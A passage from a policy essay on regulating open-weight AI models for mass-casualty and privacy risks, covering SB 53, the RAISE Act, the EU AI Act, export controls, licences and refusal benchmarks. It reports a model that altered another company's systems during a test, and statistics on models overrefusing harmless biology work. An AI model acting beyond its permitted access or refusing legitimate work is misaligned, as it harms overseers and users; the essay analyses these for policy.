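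Earlier versions of both states' laws set a higher threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100. California's legislature gave no reason in its findings for choosing 50, which is far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's framework.

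### Two invented incidents

Suppose an attacker follows an open-weight model's expert advice and releases a chemical agent in a railway station, killing 12 people, seriously injuring 60 and causing $300 million in damage. In another city, hackers follow a model's precise instructions to shut down the power grid, causing $700 million in damage but hurting nobody.

| Text | Chemical attack | Power cut |
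|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear, because "mass casualties" has no number | Covered, because the damage exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Not covered: fewer than 100 casualties | Not covered: less than $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Covered: 72 casualties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act in its final form | Covered: 72 casualties | Not covered |

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would not cover the power cut even if it did $5 billion of damage, because people carried out the attack. The laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. They have no such condition for chemical weapons, so a model that only advises a chemist on making one is covered.

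The laws also have limited consequences for the developers they cover. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The two laws that replaced it mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. After a catastrophe, it must report what happened within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company can still legally publish the weights of a model that it believes could help a chemist kill 72 people, as long as its own framework permits the release and it is honest about the risk.

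### Information that is already public

SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude the risk from information already publicly available in substantially similar form, as long as the source is not another foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Both laws therefore adopt a version of marginal risk. For example, a model's answer does not count if an attacker could find much the same chemistry in a library book.

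Under the condition about other models, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release on the grounds that a rival's open model gives the same answers, so successive releases cannot gradually raise the baseline. SB 1047 was looser because it excluded information available from any source except the very large models it covered, so a smaller open model would have counted as an existing public source.

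It is less clear how the exclusion applies to the mentor-like guidance that worried Nageswaran, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such guidance is "information" available elsewhere in a similar form.

### Open developers in California and New York

Neither state exempts open-weight models, and both define deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, which covers publishing its weights. The laws make some allowance for openness, since companies have to describe how they protect weights from theft only when those weights are unreleased. SB 1047 made a similar allowance by limiting its requirement for a shutdown capability to copies the developer controlled.

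SB 1047 would also have made developers responsible for some copies of their models that other people had modified, but it covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the bill, read literally, would have excluded the copies most likely to cause harm. This was probably a drafting mistake, because another part of the bill required developers to test for the effects of such changes.

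The two enacted laws cover only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Of these, only companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. A start-up that publishes an equally capable open model must disclose little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and the company's contact details. It must still report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

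Someone who downloads the model and trains away its safeguards usually has no duties under either law, because that takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state agency must review the definitions every year.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law by October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

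### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the model's licence lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use.

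The provider loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

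A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. The open-weight model would therefore be subject to Europe's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall outside California's and New York's laws.

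A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that would significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do, and it gives no casualty figure. So in the railway station case, a regulator would look at how much the model had helped the attacker, and the difference between 49 and 72 casualties would not decide the matter.

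The code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users, according to Özcan and colleagues. It also lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. But it exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable open-weight model already exists. That is sensible for a single model, since thieves would gain little, but it lets the most permissive developer set the standard for everyone else. California avoids this by not counting other models as public sources.

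The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, mostly to postpone rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal did not change the exemption for open models or the 10^25 threshold. In 2026, the European Parliament backed an amendment to this package that would ban AI systems for making fake intimate images.

### Personal information inside a model

The American definitions of catastrophic risk do not mention privacy, so the privacy exception comes from data protection law. In Europe, this means the GDPR and the regulators' test of whether a model is anonymous. Similarly, California's main privacy law has stated since January 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Model weights can therefore contain personal information even if nobody can read a name in them.

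The two systems differ on information that is already public. California's law excludes much of what people have lawfully made available to the general public, such as an email address on someone's own website. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. If an open model memorised that address, the address would still be personal data in Europe but probably not in California.

California treats public availability as a reason not to apply either exception. This makes more sense for weapons than for privacy. An attacker who can find a fact in a book gains little from getting it from a model, but a model can do new harm by gathering scattered public facts about one person.

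### The rescinded federal definition

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation model" in a way that suited open weights unusually well. The term covered any broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

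A model whose weights anyone can retrain should be judged by what someone could easily turn it into, regardless of its safeguards. The definition's weakness was its minimum size, which would have excluded a small model that was very good at virology.

The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. By the rough formula above, the largest version of the genome model Evo 2, with 40 billion weights and about 9 trillion letters of DNA, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 20 times the biological threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no later American law discussed here has a separate threshold for biology models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models that are designed for general output and have used 10^26 operations, and Evo 2 meets neither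 condition.

### The voluntary review

The Trump administration has published little about its voluntary safety review, which leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but does not think this means the models should be exempt from review.

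His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by an outside testing company gave the model internet access, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026 and planned to publish the weights of the next version. Under the government's policy, Meta's decision to publish would be enough to exempt that version from review.

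Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as Tse and colleagues propose and the 2023 definition implied. This answers the usual defence of the exclusion, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. MacCarthy is right about that, though closed providers can stop some attempts.

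### Publishing to everyone instead of exporting to someone

American export rules favour open release because they exempt most technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one foreign customer, but not to post it for the whole world. The exemption is meant to let scientists publish, much like NSDD-189, the Reagan-era directive on fundamental research.

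In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control, citing concerns about chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking and mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The rule excluded public weights, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes as a basic contradiction. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one. The former official Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing these controls on models.

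In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that under export law it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

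Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would have been exporting the weights, each answer or the capability itself. With open weights, the export is clearly the file that crosses the border, but export rules usually don't apply to it because they exclude published material.

The government could narrow that exclusion, as it has done before. Some encryption software remains under export control even when anyone can download it, as do files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or milling machine to make a gun. The rule on gun files is the closer analogy to model weights, because it covers files that a machine can run directly rather than instructions for a person to follow. But a gun file has only one purpose, while a model that could help someone make a weapon is mostly used for other things.

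Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious time to act is before the weights are public. Afterwards, a government can restrict advanced chips or put conditions on the cloud companies that run the largest models. Neither measure would stop someone from running a small model at home.

Just Security opposes export controls on open models themselves because developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse by Americans at home. Export rules can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For instance, a team that tests a model for dangerous knowledge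 may handle controlled technical data, and showing that data to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export.

### China's October draft

China has supplied many of the most capable open-weight models, so its export rules matter to users everywhere. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, of which 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds for AI models include 10^26 operations, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

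These criteria measure how advanced a model is rather than whether it could help someone kill people, so a model that tops a coding leaderboard could need a licence while a small model with dangerous knowledge of viruses might not. ChinaTalk describes the list as a way to gain leverage from technologies in which China dominates world production.

AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold but is already public. A successor of the same size might need permission before Moonshot could publish it. Foreign users could still reach Chinese models through websites and APIs, so the draft restricts open weights more than hosted services. By contrast, American export policy cut off access to Fable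 but did not restrict public weights.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. According to ChinaTalk, the triggers include selling or licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. An open licence offered to everyone does not clearly fall under any of these. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now.

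### Licences that forbid a use

Developers can also write the exceptions into the licence that comes with a model. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, prohibits licences from restricting the use of a program in a particular field, such as genetic research. A licence that banned work on biological weapons would therefore not be open source under it.

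This does not mean the Open Source Initiative approves of such work, which is a crime in many countries whatever the licence. The rule keeps programs easy to combine. If a thousand authors each added their own list of forbidden uses, anyone who combined their code would have to obey every list.

Responsible-AI licences restrict uses that fall under the privacy or mass-casualty exceptions. BigScience's licence for BLOOM bans using the model to generate or spread personal information that could harm someone. An early DeepSeek licence banned military use and the unauthorised spread of personal information. Meta's use policy for its Llama models forbids military and nuclear applications, work on chemical and biological weapons, and collecting or inferring private information about people without the legal right to do so.

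Some leading developers have since moved to licences without such lists. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short text that permits almost any use. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the same licence, according to National Law Review.

To enforce a ban on certain uses, a developer has to discover the misuse, identify the user, find a court with power over that person and win a remedy that matters to them. These steps are easy to imagine against a hospital but would be very hard against an anonymous attacker. As with liability law, the threat of a lawsuit would not deter someone planning a massacre. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Llama for Chinese military purposes despite Meta's ban.

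Honest users read licences, and a broad ban can put them off. An engineer who works on reactor safety may avoid Llama because Meta's policy mentions "nuclear industries", but someone who wants to build a bomb will ignore the policy.

Licences probably work better for the privacy exception than for the mass-casualty one. A company that sells a search engine that identifies strangers by their faces has an address, customers and money to lose, so a developer can sue it or a hosting company can drop it. The developer may still struggle in court, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and software sets the weights during training.

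### Are model weights speech?

Any American law that stopped a developer from publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government in the 1990s over export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

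Protected speech can still face restrictions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeal court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the code did, as opposed to what it expressed.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, which programmers write and read, because nobody writes weights one by one or can read them as text. But researchers study weights and publish them to share what they have learned, and a ban on publishing them would stop that exchange. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though that case was not about publishing a model.

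If courts followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that a restriction served an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule limited to models that, in tests, had given substantial help with mass-casualty weapons would have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard. A ban on all large open-weight models would be much less likely to meet it, because it would also stop the publication of models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

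## Who decides, and whether the exceptions stay narrow

Developers who accept both exceptions will still sometimes disagree about whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish. If several developers have similar models, the public gets one as soon as any developer releases its own. The exceptions can also expand to cover harmless material, for example if a rule about pandemics blocks a student's homework question.

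### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. None of the scientists is selfish, and each is as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic. But the most optimistic scientist decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more mistaken that scientist's judgment is likely to be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

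Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one releases its model. With twenty developers, the chance is about 64%.

Real developers share some of their errors because they use many of the same tests. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a flaw in a shared test misleads all ten, and independent errors make up the rest of each developer's 5%. The table compares this case with the two extremes and also shows the chance of a wrong decision if a majority of the ten had to approve any release.

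| Errors | At least one of ten releases | A majority of ten approves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.0003% |
| Partly shared | 21% | 3% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make a lone mistaken release less likely, but they also make voting a much weaker protection.

The *BioTIER* tests show both effects in real models. The most permissive of the 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of 398 dangerous biology questions (95%). Someone who could also use the other models would have got answers to only nine more questions, so the stricter models' refusals made almost no difference overall. Most of the models also shared a weakness, answering every question on one dangerous topic. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the 95% probably overstates how much useful help an attacker would get.

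### Allowing for the curse

A developer can correct for the curse by considering what the other developers' restraint implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a blog post, gives an example in which three developers have the same model, which is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. One thinks the model is safe, while the other two have held back because they think it is dangerous. Given all three judgments, the chance that the model is safe is only 25%, so the first developer should hold back too.

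The fact that others have not released a similar model is evidence of danger only if they have built and assessed one. It also stops being evidence if everyone holds back automatically, because then holding back doesn't reflect anyone's judgment. Sharing test results and voting is simpler and usually more accurate.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can keep their opinion but leave the decision to the group or an institution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another blog post, objects that people have often done great good by defying the consensus, as Oskar Schindler did when he saved Jews from the Nazis. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the principle might not have done good overall if everyone had followed it throughout history.

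Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, distinguishes cases by whether later checks exist. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. The curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society lacks such checks. The open release of a dangerous model fits this description well, since no later stage can stop it.

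By the same arithmetic, requiring unanimous approval can block useful releases. If ten bodies must all approve a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Still, a mistaken block can be reversed and a mistaken release cannot, which justifies some bias towards caution, but only where the possible harm is very large.

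### How restrictions spread

American science policy after the September 2001 attacks is an example of restrictions spreading. That November, the Bush administration reaffirmed the Reagan-era directive that kept most fundamental research open. But in March 2002 the White House told agencies to take more care with information about weapons of mass destruction, including information that was "sensitive but unclassified". This category had no single definition, and agencies could mostly invent their own labels and rules for it.

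In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 56 such labels. The count suggests that restrictions multiply easily if every agency can write its own. The labels did not necessarily all grow out of weapons secrecy, since some were older than 2001 and many covered police work, trade secrets or personal data. In 2010 President Obama ordered a single system to replace them.

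AI developers have recently restricted far more biology than a mass-casualty exception requires. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that caught almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In a small test in June 2026, a pseudonymous tester called seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5. The filters blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

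Anthropic did this deliberately. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August the company introduced a better filter, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The restriction had started out very broad, and it was still not narrow after this change. Fable 5 continued to divert questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

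Refusals have also increased from one version of a model to the next. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein design tasks while changing the target, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. It also included 15 plainly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse.

| Model | Refused: ordinary human proteins | Refused: toxins and dangerous pathogens | Refused: plainly harmful requests |
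|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1% |

Opus 4.7 refused ordinary protein work more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so the extra refusals added little or no safety on this test. Grok's results show that a model can refuse most of the risky requests without refusing many ordinary ones. But a high score in the middle column is not always good, because vaccine and drug researchers also work on toxins and pathogens. The result for Kimi K2.6 looks odd, since *BioTIER* found that the model refused fewer than 30% of dangerous questions. The two teams may have accessed the model differently or counted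 failed answers differently.

The measured rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on the questions asked. Most of the models in *BioTIER* answered more than 98% of its 144 harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76%, but its refusals clustered on topics close to the dangerous ones. Wrongful refusals therefore probably affect virologists and others who work on those topics the most.

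Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block many harmless questions for each dangerous one, because dangerous questions are so uncommon. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 210 harmless questions for each dangerous one. This could be worthwhile if one of the 95 would have led to a pandemic, but the developer should then give people whose harmless questions were blocked a quick way to get an answer.

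Developers are starting to do this for organisations they have vetted. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for OpenAI's biology model since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Small laboratories may still not get access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an anonymous user who said they did diabetes research complained that harmless requests were blocked and that many small laboratories cannot get the business accounts they would need. A few forum posts cannot show how common the problem is, though Carter and Butchello had warned of it.

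### Restrictions that miss the danger

Filters that block legitimate work can still let hazardous requests through. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce an unnamed protein that inspection of the attached file would reveal to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

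The main reason seems to be that filters react to words, so they can block a routine task that mentions a pathogen but miss a dangerous sequence in a data file. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model examined them, and the model itself refused only another 4%. Making such a filter stricter would block more legitimate work without necessarily catching a careful attacker. Wintermute and colleagues found early signs that models catch more hidden hazards if they can examine the data first, but the filters blocked so many tasks that they had little evidence.

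Some restrictions come too late. Armstrong gives the example of leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to detect and regulate pollution. The United States did not fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996. This is a partial reply to Scott Alexander's view that governments react strongly once a danger has done some harm. But lead did its damage slowly and invisibly, and a government would probably react much faster to a biological attack.

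Other restrictions cover too few people. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warned that American rules on screening DNA orders applied to federally funded research but did not bind every private supplier.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days or weeks | Knows the model best, but may know little about weapons | Profits from releasing its own models and from limits on rivals | Mainly to owners and customers |
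| Journal | Weeks or months | Strong on science, weaker on security | Wants to publish important papers | To its publisher and readers |
| Expert panel | Months | Potentially the broadest | Members may depend on the field for funding | Can publish its reasons and votes, but nobody elects it |
| Government | Days in an emergency, years for a law | Has secret intelligence, but uneven technical skill | May favour its own military or companies | To courts and voters, except where decisions are secret |
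| International body | Usually years | Can draw on many countries | Members defend national interests | Weak and indirect |

Developers can act fastest, but they can also change what their models refuse without asking anyone. When *BioTIER* retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the original tests, three had changed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15.

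Journals can reduce the unilateralist's curse by agreeing on a common procedure. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, an earlier version of their paper) describes how a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers. But an author whom every journal rejects can still post the paper online.

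An expert panel takes longer and may still split, as the bird flu review did. The panel's independence also matters. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises the US practice of leaving research oversight to the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, which delegates much of that oversight to committees at the institutions doing the work. It calls for a neutral body that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them.

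Governments can enforce their decisions, which the others mostly cannot do, but governments can also act hastily. DIGIT reports that the American government soon lifted the export controls that had shut down Fable 5.

The Belfer Center suggests that the government define the safety outcomes it wants and that licensed private auditors check whether developers achieve them. Auditors could probably hire specialists and adapt more quickly than an agency. But they would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose and pay them, so it would be better for the government to assign auditors.

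### Rules that keep an exception narrow

Written criteria are the most important protection, because people need a defined limit to argue that an official has exceeded it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that scientists classify their own data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. A local or regional committee would then check the classification, and only the most worrying experiments would go to the national board. This would spare most researchers a long review and let them plan around the rules.

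A deadline prevents officials from blocking a release by not deciding, but the rule has to specify what happens if they miss it. Automatic approval is reasonable for low-risk data. For the weights of a model that may help someone start a pandemic, it would be safer to pass the decision to another body with a short deadline. Appeals should go to people who did not make the original decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency already has tribunals that work this way.

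An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again, though they may do so too easily. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry is especially risky for open weights, because a developer could publish a model the day a restriction lapsed, and renewing the restriction could not undo the release. Automatic expiry therefore suits refusal filters and most data controls. For the few most dangerous models, a compulsory review with published reasons would be safer.

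Regular measurement would show whether an exception was growing. *BioTIER* has a public tracker of how often leading models refuse dangerous questions and how often they answer harmless ones. Publishing both matters because a developer could easily raise the first by making its model refuse everything, or the second by making it answer everything.

### An agreement between the United States and China

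Most leading open-weight models come from China or the United States, so an agreement between the two would leave fewer developers free to decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that both countries have an interest in such an agreement, because terrorists could misuse an open biological model against either of them. Goldsmith proposes that the United States watch online communities for signs of dangerous biological models and be willing to share warnings with China. Goldsmith also proposes that countries agree on standards for screening potentially harmful biological work in private laboratories.

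These are realistic first steps because neither side would have to open its military laboratories to the other. An agreement on the two governments' own weapons research would be much harder. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological or chemical programmes.

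Secrecy is a further obstacle to agreeing on which models are too dangerous. The two sides would have to compare tests, but a detailed list of dangerous questions could show the other side's weapons scientists what to study. They could instead keep their questions secret and exchange only the results.

Both Chinese and American models can have weak safeguards. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused harmless requests, but the study tested too few models to rule one out. China's DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each refused about 1% of the plainly harmful requests, while Z.AI's GLM-5 refused 73%. Beijing might be able to use China's draft export rules to stop a dangerous release.

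In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was only a statement, with no way to check compliance, but it shows that the two governments can agree on a narrow danger while competing over much else. A similar statement on biology could commit each government to test its most capable models before anyone publishes the weights.

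Separate tests would protect better than a single shared one, because a flaw in a shared test would mislead both countries. If each country's test independently missed 5% of dangerous models, both would miss only 0.25% of them. But if each test also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models and either country could block a release, nearly 10% of harmless models would be blocked. A joint panel with a short deadline could review models on which the tests disagree.
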